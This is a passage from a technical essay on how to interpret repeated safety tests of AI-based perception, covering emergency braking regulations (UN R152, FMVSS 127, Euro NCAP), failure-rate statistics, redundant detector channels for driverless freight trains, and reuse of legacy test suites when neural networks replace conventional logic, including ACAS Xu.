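If every run must pass, manufacturers have a strong reason to make the car consistent. But the rule means little unless it specifies the number of runs, because passing three runs is much easier than passing thirty. A rule that requires k passes in n runs is more flexible, because the authority can choose k and n to keep both risks low, as in the plans above.

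A majority vote is the special case in which more than half of the runs must pass. It makes sense if the test equipment causes most of the variation and the tester only wants to know the usual result. It is a poor rule for collisions, because extra runs raise the chance of a passing verdict for any car that passes more often than it fails. A car that hits the dummy in 30% of runs passes a best-of-three vote 78% of the time and a best-of-nine vote 90% of the time.

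Testers can also judge the car by its worst run. With pass-fail results, this is the same as requiring every run to pass. If they measure impact speed, judging by the worst run encourages the manufacturer to make rare failures less severe. An average would hide those failures, since nine clean stops and one collision at 40 km/h average only 4 km/h. But five runs have only a 41% chance of including one from the worst tenth of the car's behaviour, while twenty runs have an 88% chance. Comparing two cars by their worst runs is therefore fair only if both had the same number of runs.

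The verdict has to count every valid run. Rerunning a failed test until it passes, as software developers often do with flaky tests, is not a valid rule. Any car that can pass at all will eventually pass if it gets enough attempts, and the final result leaves out the earlier collisions.

Discarding runs selectively has a similar effect. After a collision, testers naturally look for something wrong with the test, such as a gust of wind. Suppose 30% of all runs contain a small deviation that could justify discarding them, and the laboratory looks for deviations only after failures. A true failure rate of 10% would appear as about 7%. The laboratory should check every run against the same validity criteria, preferably before anyone looks at the outcome.

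### What existing protocols prescribe

UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. The version in the Australian government's Federal Register of Legislation (2021) requires two runs of each scenario (one set-up at one speed and one load). If one of the two fails, the laboratory may repeat the scenario once, and the scenario passes if two runs succeed. This is the two-of-three rule from the table. On its own, it would pass a car with a 10% failure rate 97% of the time.

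The regulation also limits failed runs to 10% of all runs in the pedestrian category, and the same limit applies separately to the car-to-car tests. The basic pedestrian tests use a child dummy at three car speeds and two loads, which makes six scenarios and twelve runs. One failure leads to a thirteenth run, and 1 in 13 is within the limit, but a second failure exceeds it.

If every run has the same failure probability and the laboratory tests no additional speeds, a bad car that fails 10% of runs passes the category 62% of the time, compared with 84% without the 10% limit. Under the same assumptions, a good car that fails 1% of runs passes 99% of the time.

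Besides the count, the regulation requires the manufacturer and the technical service (the organisation that carries out the tests for the authority) to analyse the root cause of every failed run and add the analysis to the test report. If they can't attribute the failure to a deviation in the test set-up, the technical service may test at any other speed in the required range. The manufacturer must also submit documents showing that the system performs reliably.

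Seiniger, in *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches*, explains why newer approval rules allow retests. Artificial targets never fully represent real objects and can themselves cause malfunctions, so he considers limited retesting appropriate if the criteria are clear. This is a fair reason to investigate a failed run, but a detector that occasionally misses a dummy may also miss a pedestrian. Without the root-cause analysis, a successful retest would not show whether the target or the detector had caused the earlier failure.

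The rule was added to the regulation later. According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the international car makers' organisation OICA supported treating unsuccessful tests statistically. The UN working party first deleted the paragraph and postponed the question to its next session. A proposal on the robustness of these braking systems later passed, and the change took effect on 3 January 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*.

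The United States has a stricter requirement. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, the car must brake so that it does not collide with the pedestrian mannequin. The requirement sets no number of runs or permitted share of failures. Testers can also choose from a wide range of conditions, such as any speed from 10 to 80 km/h in the test where the car ahead is stopped and the driver does not brake.

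A manufacturer that wants a 95% chance of completing 100 such runs without a collision needs a pass probability of about 0.9995 in each. Demonstrating this by counting passes would take over 5,800 clean runs. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, considers its requirements practicable. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that many cars from the 2019 and 2020 model years repeatedly avoided the mannequin, even at higher speeds than the agency's earlier procedures prescribed. But repeated success may be weak evidence of reliability, since five clean runs in a row leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure probability.

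Euro NCAP is in between. When a plain run misses the predicted colour, it uses the fourth rule in the table above, where a run "passes" if the car achieves the predicted colour. A car that does so half the time has a 62.5% chance of passing such a check, compared with 50% if the laboratory accepted the first run as final. This may be tolerable for a consumer rating based on several random checks, but it would be a weak basis for approval.

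### Measuring the margin

Testers learn more from each run if they measure how close the car came to failing, as well as recording whether it hit the dummy. Some approval rules already limit a measured value, such as impact speed. In the 2021 text of the UN regulation, a light van travelling at 50 km/h may hit the child dummy at up to 35 or 40 km/h, depending on the van's load and build. GlobalAutoRegs lists a later series of amendments with stricter pedestrian requirements, which countries were to phase in from May 2024. For heavy trucks approaching another vehicle, the table that Seiniger reproduces allows no impact at relative speeds up to 70 km/h, but allows impact speeds of up to 28 km/h at a relative speed of 80 km/h and 42 km/h at 90 km/h.

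Impact speed is useful for judging failures but doesn't show how narrow a pass was, because every stop without contact gives 0 km/h. Better measures of how narrow a pass was are the smallest distance between the car and the dummy, or the time reserve, which is how long before the last possible moment the car began to brake.

Suppose ten runs give an average reserve of 0.30 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.10 seconds, so the average is three standard deviations above zero. If the reserve follows a normal distribution, statistical tables show that for ten runs, 2.91 standard deviations are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5%. Counting passes would require 59 runs without a failure to reach the same conclusion.

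The saving depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose that in 90% of runs the car recognises the dummy promptly and brakes with a reserve of about 0.33 seconds, but in the other 10% it first mistakes the dummy for part of the background and brakes 0.2 seconds too late. Ten runs have a 35% chance of including no late detection. In that case, the tester would see ten values close to 0.33 seconds and calculate a failure probability of practically zero, although the car hits the dummy in 10% of runs.

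Learned detectors can easily behave like this, because a score just below the threshold may delay recognition by several images. Testers should therefore plot every value and look for separate groups before calculating an average. They should also record earlier steps, such as the time of first detection, because a late detection may show up there even if the car still stops. Valle and colleagues use computer methods to group failures by type before comparing them, which also prevents two different faults from being counted as one.

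No analysis can find a second group of runs that doesn't appear in the data. After ten clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate from counting is still 26%, and the tester should report it alongside the margin. The lower figure is justified only if there is other evidence, such as from replayed recordings, that the car does not sometimes behave entirely differently.

### When runs are not independent

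All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the pass probability stays the same. Böhme distinguishes two kinds of flaky test. In the first, which he attributes to non-determinism, the outcomes are independent and come from the same probability distribution. In the second, some state changes between runs. For example, if a tester enters "1+1" twice on a calculator without clearing it, the second entry produces 1+11+1 and a different answer.

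A car can carry state from one run to the next too. Its processor warms up and may slow down, the brakes heat up, and the software may adjust the camera calibration as the car drives. Even if the model is frozen, other parts of the software may store data from earlier runs. The test equipment can also change, for instance if repeated impacts bend the dummy.

The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose the camera calibrates itself whenever the car starts. In 90% of starts the calibration is correct and the car passes every run, and in the other 10% it is slightly off and the car fails every run. A tester who starts the car once and records 59 clean runs would report a failure probability below 5%. But those runs sampled only one start, and a car with this 10% failure rate would pass all 59 runs in 90% of such tests.

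Böhme recommends running each test from exactly the same state, which software testers can do by restoring a saved copy of the program and its environment. A laboratory testing a car on a track can only approximate this. The UN regulation allows up to 100 km of driving beforehand to initialise the sensors, if the manufacturer requests it, and requires brake temperatures between 65 and 100 °C before each run. The US standard prescribes the same temperature range. It also requires driving the car at 10 km/h or more for at least one minute, then keeping it switched on until the test.

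Restoring the same state makes the runs comparable, but the result applies only to that state. A car that performs well a minute after starting may not do so after two hours in summer traffic. To cover this variation, testers can choose several states in advance, spread the runs over different starts and days, and randomize their order. They should treat all runs from one start as a group until they have shown that restarting the car makes no difference.

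Böhme suggests checking independence with the turning point test. The tester lists the measurements in the order of the runs and counts the turning points, which are values higher or lower than both neighbours. Three different values can appear in six orders, and in four of these the middle value is the highest or the lowest. If the runs are independent and nothing changes, turning points should therefore make up about two-thirds of the values, excluding the first and last. For n runs, the expected number is 2(n − 2)/3 and the variance is (16n − 29)/90.

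With 20 runs, the tester expects 12 turning points with a standard deviation of 1.8. Fewer than 9 or more than 15 would be suspicious. Too few suggest that neighbouring runs resemble each other, perhaps because the car is still warming up. Too many suggest that the results alternate, perhaps because the laboratory uses two slightly different dummies in turn. Neighbouring results in a list of passes and fails are too often equal for this count to work, so it needs a finely measured value such as the time reserve.

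The test often misses a slow drift. If the reserve shrinks by a thousandth of a second per run while random variation is a hundred times as large, the number of turning points hardly changes. Plotting the reserve against the run number, or comparing the first and second halves of the series, is more likely to reveal the drift. Neither check can detect a state that stays the same throughout the session, such as the faulty calibration in the example, so the tester has to restart the car to find it.

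## What repeated tests can say about safety in service

Fifty-nine runs of the running example without a failure put the upper bound on the failure probability just below 5%, but only for that one test case. In service, the car also encounters children, cyclists and people in dark clothes in the rain. Its failure rate in service depends on how well it handles each situation and how often each occurs. Another 10,000 runs of the same test would tighten the bound for that test case but provide no evidence about the other situations.

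### Weighting failures by exposure

Exposure is how often a vehicle meets a given scenario in service. If scenario i occurs rᵢ times per hour and the car fails in it with probability qᵢ, the overall failure rate λ (failures per hour) is

λ = r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + … + rₙqₙ

If the r values are shares of all situations instead of hourly rates, the same sum gives the probability of failure in a randomly chosen situation. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) writes this sum for a neural network, adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network classifies wrongly. The paper notes that the sum equals the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems.

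In this invented example, only automatic braking can prevent a collision:

| Situation | Share of situations | Failure probability | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing by day | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Adult crossing a lit street at night | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The car fails in 0.68% of situations, and the bicycle on the unlit road accounts for almost three-quarters of the failures. If the manufacturer eliminated every daytime failure, the failure rate would fall only to 0.59%. A laboratory that tested only the two common situations would report 0.18%, just over a quarter of the actual rate.

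A cautious laboratory would assume that the car always fails in untested situations. If these make up 1% of the situations the car meets, the laboratory cannot claim a failure rate below 1.18%, however often it repeats the other tests. To claim a rate below 0.1%, it would have to show, among other things, that untested situations make up less than 0.1% of those the car meets.

The shares also vary from place to place. If the bicycle situation made up 3% of the total instead of 1%, and the share of daytime crossings fell by the same amount, the same car would fail in about 1.7% of situations. An assessor therefore needs exposure data from the area where the car will operate, and should ask how old the data are.

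### How many hours would be enough

Testers can avoid estimating the shares by driving the car in normal traffic, where each situation turns up as often as it does in service. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours without a failure, which parallels the 3/n approximation for runs. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7/λ hours.

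| Claimed failure rate | Hours without a failure | Time for 1,000 vehicles running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

The failure rate in the last row is roughly what aviation requires of equipment whose failure could bring down an airliner. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method can demonstrate rates this low in a realistic amount of testing. Their conclusion covers reliability growth models, which extrapolate the future failure rate from its trend as programmers find and repair faults.

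Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used a Bayesian argument to show that, if an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, the probability of surviving another t hours after T hours without a failure is T/(T + t). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of completing a second year, and 95% confidence in one failure-free year requires 19 years of failure-free testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its strictest safety level, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

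*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of American traffic at the time, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times by then.

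These calculations assume that the tester knows only the number of hours and failures. The replies to them also use other knowledge, so their conclusions are only as reliable as that knowledge.

### Testing the dangerous situations more often

Most hours of driving are uneventful and provide little evidence about emergency braking. Suppose that a car meets a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours and never fails at any other time. To fail at most once in a billion hours, it can fail in no more than one in 100,000 dangerous situations. Testers can show this with 300,000 simulated runs of such situations, drawn at random, without a failure. If a simulator completes one run a minute, that takes 5,000 hours of computing instead of three billion hours of driving.

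Testers can also run dangerous situations more often than they occur in service and correct for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. They weight each failure by the situation's share in service divided by its share in the test. In the earlier example, the bicycle on the unlit road makes up 1% of situations. If it makes up half of 1,000 test runs, the car will fail about 250 of them, and each failure will have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weighted sum is about 5, or 0.5% of the 1,000 runs, which matches the table.

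The method assumes that the testers know where failures can occur. If they never sample a situation, weighting the results cannot account for it. In the example with one dangerous situation per 10,000 hours, suppose the car also fails once per 100 million hours in situations that nobody considered dangerous. The true failure rate is then eleven times the claimed one, and none of the 300,000 runs could have revealed it. This is a real concern with learned components because they can fail in conditions that engineers do not expect to cause trouble. Engineers expect problems in rain and darkness, but a detector may also miss a pedestrian in front of a particular wall on a sunny day.

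The estimate depends just as directly on the exposure data. If dangerous situations occur ten times as often as assumed, so do the failures. The estimate also depends on the simulator, and Bensalem and colleagues warn that a network may process a photo-realistic image differently from a real one.

### Counting the evidence from before the test

Assessors usually start with some knowledge of the system from its design, its development records and perhaps the service history of an earlier version. With conservative Bayesian inference, they express this knowledge as a limited statement and assume the worst about everything it leaves open.

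Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that a system fails at most once in 10 billion hours. The required rate is one in a billion. The least favourable case consistent with this statement is a 90% probability that the rate is exactly one in 10 billion and a 10% probability that it is just above one in a billion. After T hours without a failure, the odds that the system meets the requirement are

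(0.9/0.1) × e^((10⁻⁹ − 10⁻¹⁰)T)

Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 830 million hours of testing. That is a little over a quarter of the original three billion hours, but still far too many. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 3.3 billion hours, so the prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no testing, but the claim then depends entirely on the documents.

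For hand-written software, such arguments sometimes start from the belief that the program may have no dangerous faults. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone can say this of a learned model, because its failures are too easy to find. A good service record for the previous version is probably a better starting point, but it helps only if the new version is no worse, and retraining can break behaviour that used to work.

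### Redundant channels: a driverless freight train

Engineers can also combine several imperfect detectors so that the system fails only if all of them fail. If two detectors each miss 4% of obstacles, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.16% of cases. Under that assumption, testers can measure each detector's miss rate in an afternoon and multiply the two to get the combined rate.

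A team at the University of Bremen applied this idea to freight trains with no staff on board. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) presented the calculation first, and *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) later extended it. Both papers consider trains on ordinary open lines and limit the speed to 120 km/h because the team found no reliable failure data for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

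In this architecture, learned components handle only perception. A conventional control unit, which engineers can certify under existing railway standards, decides whether to slow down, stop with the normal brakes or make an emergency stop. The signalling system keeps other trains off the line, so the obstacle detector only has to find unexpected things such as people, fallen trees or a car on a level crossing.

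Each detection module has two channels, with separate cameras, processor boards and power supplies. One uses conventional image processing and the other a convolutional neural network. A voter compares their results. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module reports one. If both do but disagree on the distance, the module reports the shorter one. The dangerous failure is reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle.

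The team took one such failure in 10 million hours as tolerable, which corresponds to the second-highest of four safety integrity levels. The argument is that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision, though Peleska and colleagues add that this may not hold for dangerous goods. The railway standards do not yet set a figure for driverless operation.

To test the classifier, the team proposes to divide the possible input images into classes that the network treats alike. Some classes contain obstacles it recognises, and others contain obstacles it misses. Testers then draw obstacle images at random from a large collection until they have seen every known class, and repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is.

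The mathematics comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of cards. With 100 equally common cards, the average is about 519. If a rare card appears in only one packet out of 10,000, the collector needs about 30,000 packets for a 95% chance of finding it. In the network test, the equivalent of a rare card is a class of obstacles that the network misses and nobody has noticed. Testers assume that such a class exists, calculate how many images they would need to be almost certain of encountering it, and draw that many. If it does not appear, they add its assumed probability to the measured error rate as a safety margin.

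Dividing the images into classes gives testers a reason to believe they have exercised the whole network. The limit on statistical testing still applies, because ruling out an unnoticed class with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 images, as with the rare card. The images must also represent what trains encounter. Peleska and colleagues tried their method of finding classes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed.

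**Combining the channels.** For the calculation, the team assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggested to them that neither type of channel could yet get below 2%. They also assumed that an obstacle, or an image too poor to use, occurs twice in 24 hours. They built a Markov model, which lists a system's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. The model included faults in the cameras, wiring and voter, but these mattered little compared with the channels' misses.

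| Arrangement | Channels that must all miss | Dangerous failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 4 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 6 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Tolerable | – | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

A single module fails about once in 7,500 hours, which is 1,300 times too often. Two modules come close to the required rate. With three modules, and an emergency stop whenever they disagree, the failure rate is almost 300 times lower than required. However, this arrangement causes unnecessary stops, since one false alarm is enough to trigger one. Peleska and colleagues suggest accepting the verdict of two modules out of three once the channels have improved.

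Because six channels must fail together, the result varies with the sixth power of the miss rate. At 2% per channel, the product rule gives 5 × 10⁻¹² per hour, and at 10% it gives 8 × 10⁻⁸, only just within the limit. An error in the assumed 4% can therefore change the result greatly and still leave it within the limit, but there is much less room for error in the assumption that the channels fail independently.

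To test whether the two channels' misses are independent, the Bremen team uses an algorithm to identify the pixels that determined each channel's result for every test image. The team then compares the two sets of pixels with a chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical association. If one channel recognises a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille, the team counts them as independent. If the test finds a dependence, the developers must retrain the network or change its structure. Fog, snow and sandstorms can obscure every camera's view at once, but the team expects at least one channel to detect this and stop the train.

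Even if the channels miss obstacles for different reasons, it is doubtful that their misses are independent, because some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose that 10% of obstacles are dark objects on dark ballast, and that each channel misses 40% of these and none of the rest. Each channel still misses 4% of all obstacles. But all six miss the same obstacle in 0.1 × 0.4⁶, or 0.04%, of cases, even if they use different pixels and their misses on dark objects are independent. The train would then fail to report an obstacle about once in 29,000 hours, which is 100,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence and about 340 times the tolerable rate.

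Counting joint misses is a more direct check. In 10,000 obstacle images, two independent channels would both miss about 16, while the two channels in the example with dark objects would both miss about 160. A modest test can therefore reveal a strong dependence between two channels, but it cannot show that six are independent. To stay within the tolerable rate, all six may miss the same obstacle at most about once in 830,000 obstacles. Showing this directly would take 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. At two obstacles a day, one train would need 30 million hours to meet them, which is the same figure that the table of testing hours gives for a system with no redundancy.

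Butler and Finelli had already made this objection about conventional programs written by separate teams. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that such programs fail independently when failure rates are very low, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom. A large image collection could make testing on 2.5 million obstacles more practical than testing for 30 million hours on the line, but only if the images are independent and representative, and accelerated testing depends on the same assumptions.

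Both Bremen papers acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. A network's blind spot is a systematic fault, because every copy of the network has it. The team therefore relies on two newer standards, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO 21448, for the learned part, and concludes that such freight trains are certifiable today. The figures support only the weaker conclusion that the design would be safe enough if the assumed miss rate and the independence hold on real railway images.

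### What safe.trAIn could and could not demonstrate

The German research project safe.trAIn approached a similar problem, obstacle detection for a driverless regional train, without calculating a failure rate. Its safety case starts from a list of 22 things that can go wrong with a learned component, such as biased data, inaccurate labels or a lack of robustness. According to *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), the project broke each concern down into requirements that assessors can check, with a threshold where possible, and then looked for evidence that the system meets them.

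The project found usable methods for most of the list. For example, developers can check for overfitting with training curves and performance analyses, and for hardware problems by running the function on the computer that will go into the train. They can also run it in shadow mode, in which it processes data from real journeys but does not control the train. Shadow mode is also a cheap way to collect data on exposure.

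The project could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns:

| Concern | What was missing | Calculation that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between synthetic and real data | A convincing demonstration that the gap does not matter | Accelerated testing in simulation |
| Unreliability in corner cases | Methods to find the rare cases and to recognise unfamiliar ones in operation | The exposure-weighted sum |
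| Uncertainty in the model's output | Work on this topic, which the project did not cover | Any use of the model's own confidence to trigger a safe stop |
| Data drift | Application of existing monitoring methods to this train | Exposure figures that stay valid in service |

The list's four gaps are in the places where a number such as 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ needs support, even though the number looks more precise than the list. Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim that the list is complete, and they say experts must set some thresholds by judgement because nobody can determine how much a given concern affects the safety of the whole train. Even if a system met every threshold, its failure rate could still be unknown.

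The project left out a further concern, that the things to be detected might change, on the grounds that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is reasonable for people themselves, but less obviously so for what they ride or carry. Electric scooters, for example, are a recent addition to the roads.

### Guarantees in two steps

Bensalem and colleagues propose analysing the whole system and the learned component separately, then connecting the results. They aim for a statistical guarantee, P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, which means the error probability is at most ε with confidence greater than 1 − δ. They do not expect proof that the component never fails.

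At the component level, the proposal is to run the network alongside a monitor. Developers record the network's internal representations of known inputs, group similar ones together and draw a box around each group. Some boxes contain correct decisions and others wrong ones. In service, the monitor accepts a decision if the new input falls into a box of correct decisions and rejects it if the input falls into a box of wrong ones. The guarantee limits both the probability of error inside each box and how often an input falls outside all the boxes that the monitor can judge.

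This separates poor performance on familiar inputs from unfamiliarity, which need different remedies. A train that meets too many unfamiliar inputs can slow down, for example, which delays it but doesn't make it less safe. But the number of examples still limits each part. For an error bound of 0.001%, a box needs about 300,000 correct examples. With 1,000 boxes and 95% confidence in each, up to 50 of the bounds may be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, developers need about 3.3 times as many examples per box. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two parts into a single guarantee to future work.

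Independence also matters when relating perception errors to the safety of the whole vehicle. According to Bensalem and colleagues, one average error rate for the perception component is enough if its failures are independent of failures elsewhere. Otherwise the analysis has to consider the error probability for each input. Emergency braking needs the per-input analysis. On a wet road at night, the camera tends to detect a pedestrian later and the car takes longer to stop, so multiplying an average detection rate by an average braking performance will make the car look safer than it is.

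## Deciding which tests written for a non-AI version still serve

A manufacturer that replaces a hand-written pedestrian detector with a neural network already has a test suite, often one that took years to build. Rerunning it unchanged is the cheapest policy, and there is a good argument for it, since the car must brake for pedestrians however it detects them. A separate suite could even do harm, because if the network has to pass tests that the old detector never faced, a manufacturer may keep a worse detector that is cheaper to approve.

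The argument against relying on the old suite is that it could be small only because of how the old program worked. Suppose that program handled distance, clothing and light in separate routines that could not affect one another. With ten values of each, 30 test cases were enough to test every value. A network combines its inputs from the first layer on, so it might fail only for one particular combination of the three, and there are 1,000 combinations.

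*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of detecting other aircraft. Engineers can analyse a radar from the bottom up because they can model every step of a detection, from the physics of the pulse to the algorithms that process the echo. A camera image depends on too many things to model in practice, so engineers train a network and measure statistically how well it performs as a whole.

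Whether a test still serves depends on what it measures. A track run with a dummy measures what the car does, so it stays valid whatever is inside the car. Code coverage, the share of program code that the tests execute, was useful only because the code in the non-AI version contained the rules.

### Four questions for each test

An assessor can go through the old suite one test at a time and ask:

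1. Does the test check behaviour that a tester can observe from outside the component? If so, it is a candidate for keeping.
2. Does its oracle still work? Many stored tests compare the output with a recording from the old version, for example a box around the pedestrian that has to match within two pixels. A network may draw an equally good box that is five pixels wider. The tester can keep the image but needs a new expected result.
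3. Did one test case stand for a whole class of inputs? If so, the tester has to find out why it could. A reason in the physics of braking survives a change of detector. If the reason lay in the old program, the class now needs more cases.
4. Does the test, or the rule for when testing is complete, rely on the structure of the code? If so, it now provides evidence only about the conventional software around the network.

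| Existing test | Decision | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box performance, such as CPFA-50 | Keep | Repeat runs, and add cases between the old ones |
| Boundary values from the requirement | Keep | Repeat runs |
| Boundary values from the old program | Replace | Look for the network's own boundary |
| Timing | Keep | Measure on the final hardware |
| Fault injection from outside | Keep | Add partial faults, such as a dirty lens |
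| Fault injection inside the program | Rewrite | Put the faults in the stored weights |
| Interface conformance | Keep | Check what the values mean as well as their format |
| Structural code coverage | Keep for conventional code | Do not count it as evidence about the network |

For black-box performance tests, the oracle (no contact with the dummy) still works. Only the third question is a problem, because a detector may fail at speeds between the six tested.

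### Why the old boundary values can miss

Testers divide inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, so that one test case can represent each group. They add boundary-value tests at the edges of the classes because programmers often make mistakes there, such as writing "less than" instead of "at most".

In the running example, the car needs about 11 m to stop from 50 km/h, so it must start braking at least 0.8 seconds before it would reach the dummy's line. Suppose the old program brakes when the radar shows that 1.2 seconds or less remain. The tester checks that the car does not brake at 1.3 seconds and does brake at 1.2 and 1.1. The rule does not depend on clothing, so one dummy can represent all pedestrians.

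Suppose that a trained network in effect brakes at 1.7 − d seconds, where d is the darkness of the pedestrian's clothing, from 0 for white to 1 for black. The standard dummy has a d of 0.5, so the network brakes for it at 1.2 seconds and passes all three tests. For a pedestrian in black it brakes at 0.7 seconds, and the car crosses the pedestrian's line at about 17 km/h. The tester examined the boundary closely, but only for one darkness of clothing, a variable that the old rule didn't contain.

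Testers can look for the new boundary by changing one input until the decision flips, then repeatedly halving the interval between the last two values. Ten halvings narrow one second to about a millisecond. This method assumes the decision flips only once, but a network might brake at 1.1 and 0.9 seconds and not at 1.0. Boundaries that come from the requirement, such as the 0.8 seconds or the ends of the speed range, remain good test points for any detector.

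### Timing, faults and interfaces

Gariel and colleagues separate runtime requirements from performance requirements. Testers can use traditional methods to check latency, throughput, determinism and execution errors, even for a neural network, but they need statistics to judge how well the network detects things.

In a fault-injection test, engineers deliberately cause a fault and check that the system responds safely. If they unplug the camera, freeze its image or delay its messages, the car should warn the driver and switch to a defined fallback, whichever detector it has. Faults inside the old program are different, because engineers chose them from their knowledge of its variables and branches. In a neural network, the obvious place to inject faults is the stored weights. In the common 32-bit format, flipping one bit can change a weight from 0.5 to 0.50000006 or to 1.7 × 10³⁸. A damaged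 network may still return a normal-looking answer such as "no pedestrian", so the test should check whether a checksum or another monitor detects the damage.

Interface conformance tests check the format, units, value range and update rate of messages between components. These tests all still apply to an AI component, but they don't detect changes in what a field means, and the same field may now mean something different. If the old detector was right in 90% of the cases where it reported a confidence of 0.9, and the network is right in only 70%, the network's messages can pass all these tests while the planner makes worse decisions.

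### Why code coverage says little about a network

Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed. It reveals rules that no test has exercised. The aviation software standard DO-178 also requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and back. Gariel and colleagues explain that this tracing fails for neural networks because their function is encoded in the parameters.

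The code that runs a simple neural network repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces negative sums with zero. Processing one photograph normally executes every statement and both outcomes of the check for negative sums, so a single test gives 100% branch coverage. Coverage would be the same if the weights were random numbers and the network detected nothing.

Researchers have proposed counting neurons (the units that compute these sums) instead of lines, so that a test suite is complete once every neuron has produced a non-zero output. Unlike line coverage, this measure depends on the weights. But a small network with 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, conceivable combinations of active and inactive neurons. Even if most can never occur, a few images can activate every neuron while leaving almost all the possible combinations untried.

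### Aircraft collision avoidance: a network in place of a table

The best-documented case of neural networks replacing conventional logic comes from aviation. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of an approaching aircraft and advise a manoeuvre. In ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, the horizontal logic gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn or strong right turn. Its developers calculated a score for each advisory in millions of situations and stored the scores in a table. The situations differ in the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

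The table takes up more than 2 GB even after the developers thinned it out by a factor of 180, which is too much for certified avionics computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the table's scores.

They then ran what amounts to a back-to-back test at every point of the table. The network chose a different advisory in 2.02% of situations, but it had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Agreement with the table was clearly not the same as safety, and both were worth measuring.

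The network failed the timing requirement, which carried over unchanged from the old version. The system has to produce an advisory every second for up to 30 intruders, and the network took 50 times as long as the table. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced the large network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. They compared several versions with an updated table in 10 million encounters.

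| System | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.47 | 67% | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.85 | 57% | 4.8% |
| After removing a jump in the training scores | 1.56 | 61% | 4.4% |
| After also training with online costs | 1.45 | 65% | 3.1% |

The online costs in the last row are an example of an interface problem. The system adjusts the table's scores in flight, such as to stop it from ending a strong turn too early. The training method had widened the gap between the best and second-best scores, so the same adjustment changed the networks' decisions less than it changed the table's. The networks produced five scores in the right format, but the next stage could not use them in the same way until the developers retrained the networks with the adjustments included.

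If every encounter counts equally, the table had about 1,472 near collisions and the final networks 1,451. Two independent samples of this size would often differ by 50 through chance, so the result supports the claim that the networks are about as safe as the table, but not that they are safer. The first version's excess of more than 370 near collisions is far too large to be due to chance. Since all the systems flew the same encounters, the most informative comparison would count the encounters in which only one system had a near collision.

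Julian and colleagues show two encounters in which a near collision occurred with the table but not with the network. In one, the network alerted seven seconds earlier, and in the other it chose the opposite turn. They attribute such cases to the network's smooth transitions between table points, whereas the table uses the nearest entry.

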